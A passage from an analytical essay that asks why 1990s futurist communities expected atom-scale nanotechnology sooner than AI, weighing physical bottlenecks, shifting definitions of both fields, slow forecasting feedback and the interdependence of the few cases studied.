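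A second explanation is that the forecasters overlooked bottlenecks. The ideal tool for building an assembler is another assembler. *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, a 1996 message to the Extropian list, made this objection. It said that an assembler would contain millions of atoms, and that nobody seemed to have made much progress since IBM spelled out its name with 35. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* calls Drexler's 1991 thesis an impressive first theoretical attempt, but adds that matter behaves so differently at that scale that the engineering problems may be impossible to solve. The chemist George Whitesides told MIT Technology Review that experts' enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as they learned more about building at that scale.

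The 1996 objection shows that some people saw the bottleneck, and Finney and Moss also expected nanotechnology to run into trouble. Advocates lacked a way to tell whether a known obstacle would take five years or fifty to overcome. Hanson made a similar mistake in the other direction by treating an obstacle to hand-written AI as an obstacle to all AI.

Changing definitions made the errors harder to see. Kurzweil noted in 2006 that "nanotechnology" had come to include anything with working parts smaller than 100 nanometres, and that computer chips had already passed that mark. By that standard nanotechnology had arrived, although the kind that builds objects atom by atom had not. Counting chips from a neighbouring field made nanotechnology look more advanced than it was. The definition of AI narrowed instead, so the field looked further behind than it was. Hall had written a program in the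 1990s that designed computer processors, and people were already starting to call such work "design automation" instead of AI.

The forecasters also got little useful feedback. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) records a debate in which Hanson complained that everyone on the list had a different theory of rapid change, so no theory received enough criticism to improve. He had tried to get the group to examine one theory properly, that of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Vinge responded by ranking several scenarios. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff from a network of many small computing devices, and the next most likely was no takeoff, because software would become too complex to manage. Hanson gave up, adding that Drexler too had expressed dramatic opinions about timing in private but, as far as Hanson knew, had not defended them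 in public.

Finney reported in 1999 that players of the Foresight Exchange, a website where people bet play money on future events, expected nanotechnology in the early 2020s. They could see one another's prices but had to wait more than twenty years to learn that they were wrong. AI researchers, by contrast, could train a system, test it and correct their ideas within weeks. This faster feedback probably helped AI advance, as well as helping people forecast it.

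The cases best support a combination of the first two explanations. Physical obstacles delayed nanotechnology, emulation and brain implants. Unlike AI, none of the three had a product whose profits paid for removing its obstacles. Changing definitions and slow feedback explain why people stayed wrong for so long, but not why AI overtook the others.

Three cases are weak evidence for any of this, and these three are not independent. Kurzweil and Hall met at a Foresight Institute event, the Extropians read Drexler, and Yudkowsky's 2015 date for nanotechnology matches the one Drexler gave *Wired*. A single influential mistake could account for much of the pattern. The choice of communities also affects which technology seems to be expected too soon. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A history of AI laboratories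 in the 1960s would therefore suggest that AI is the technology people expect too soon.
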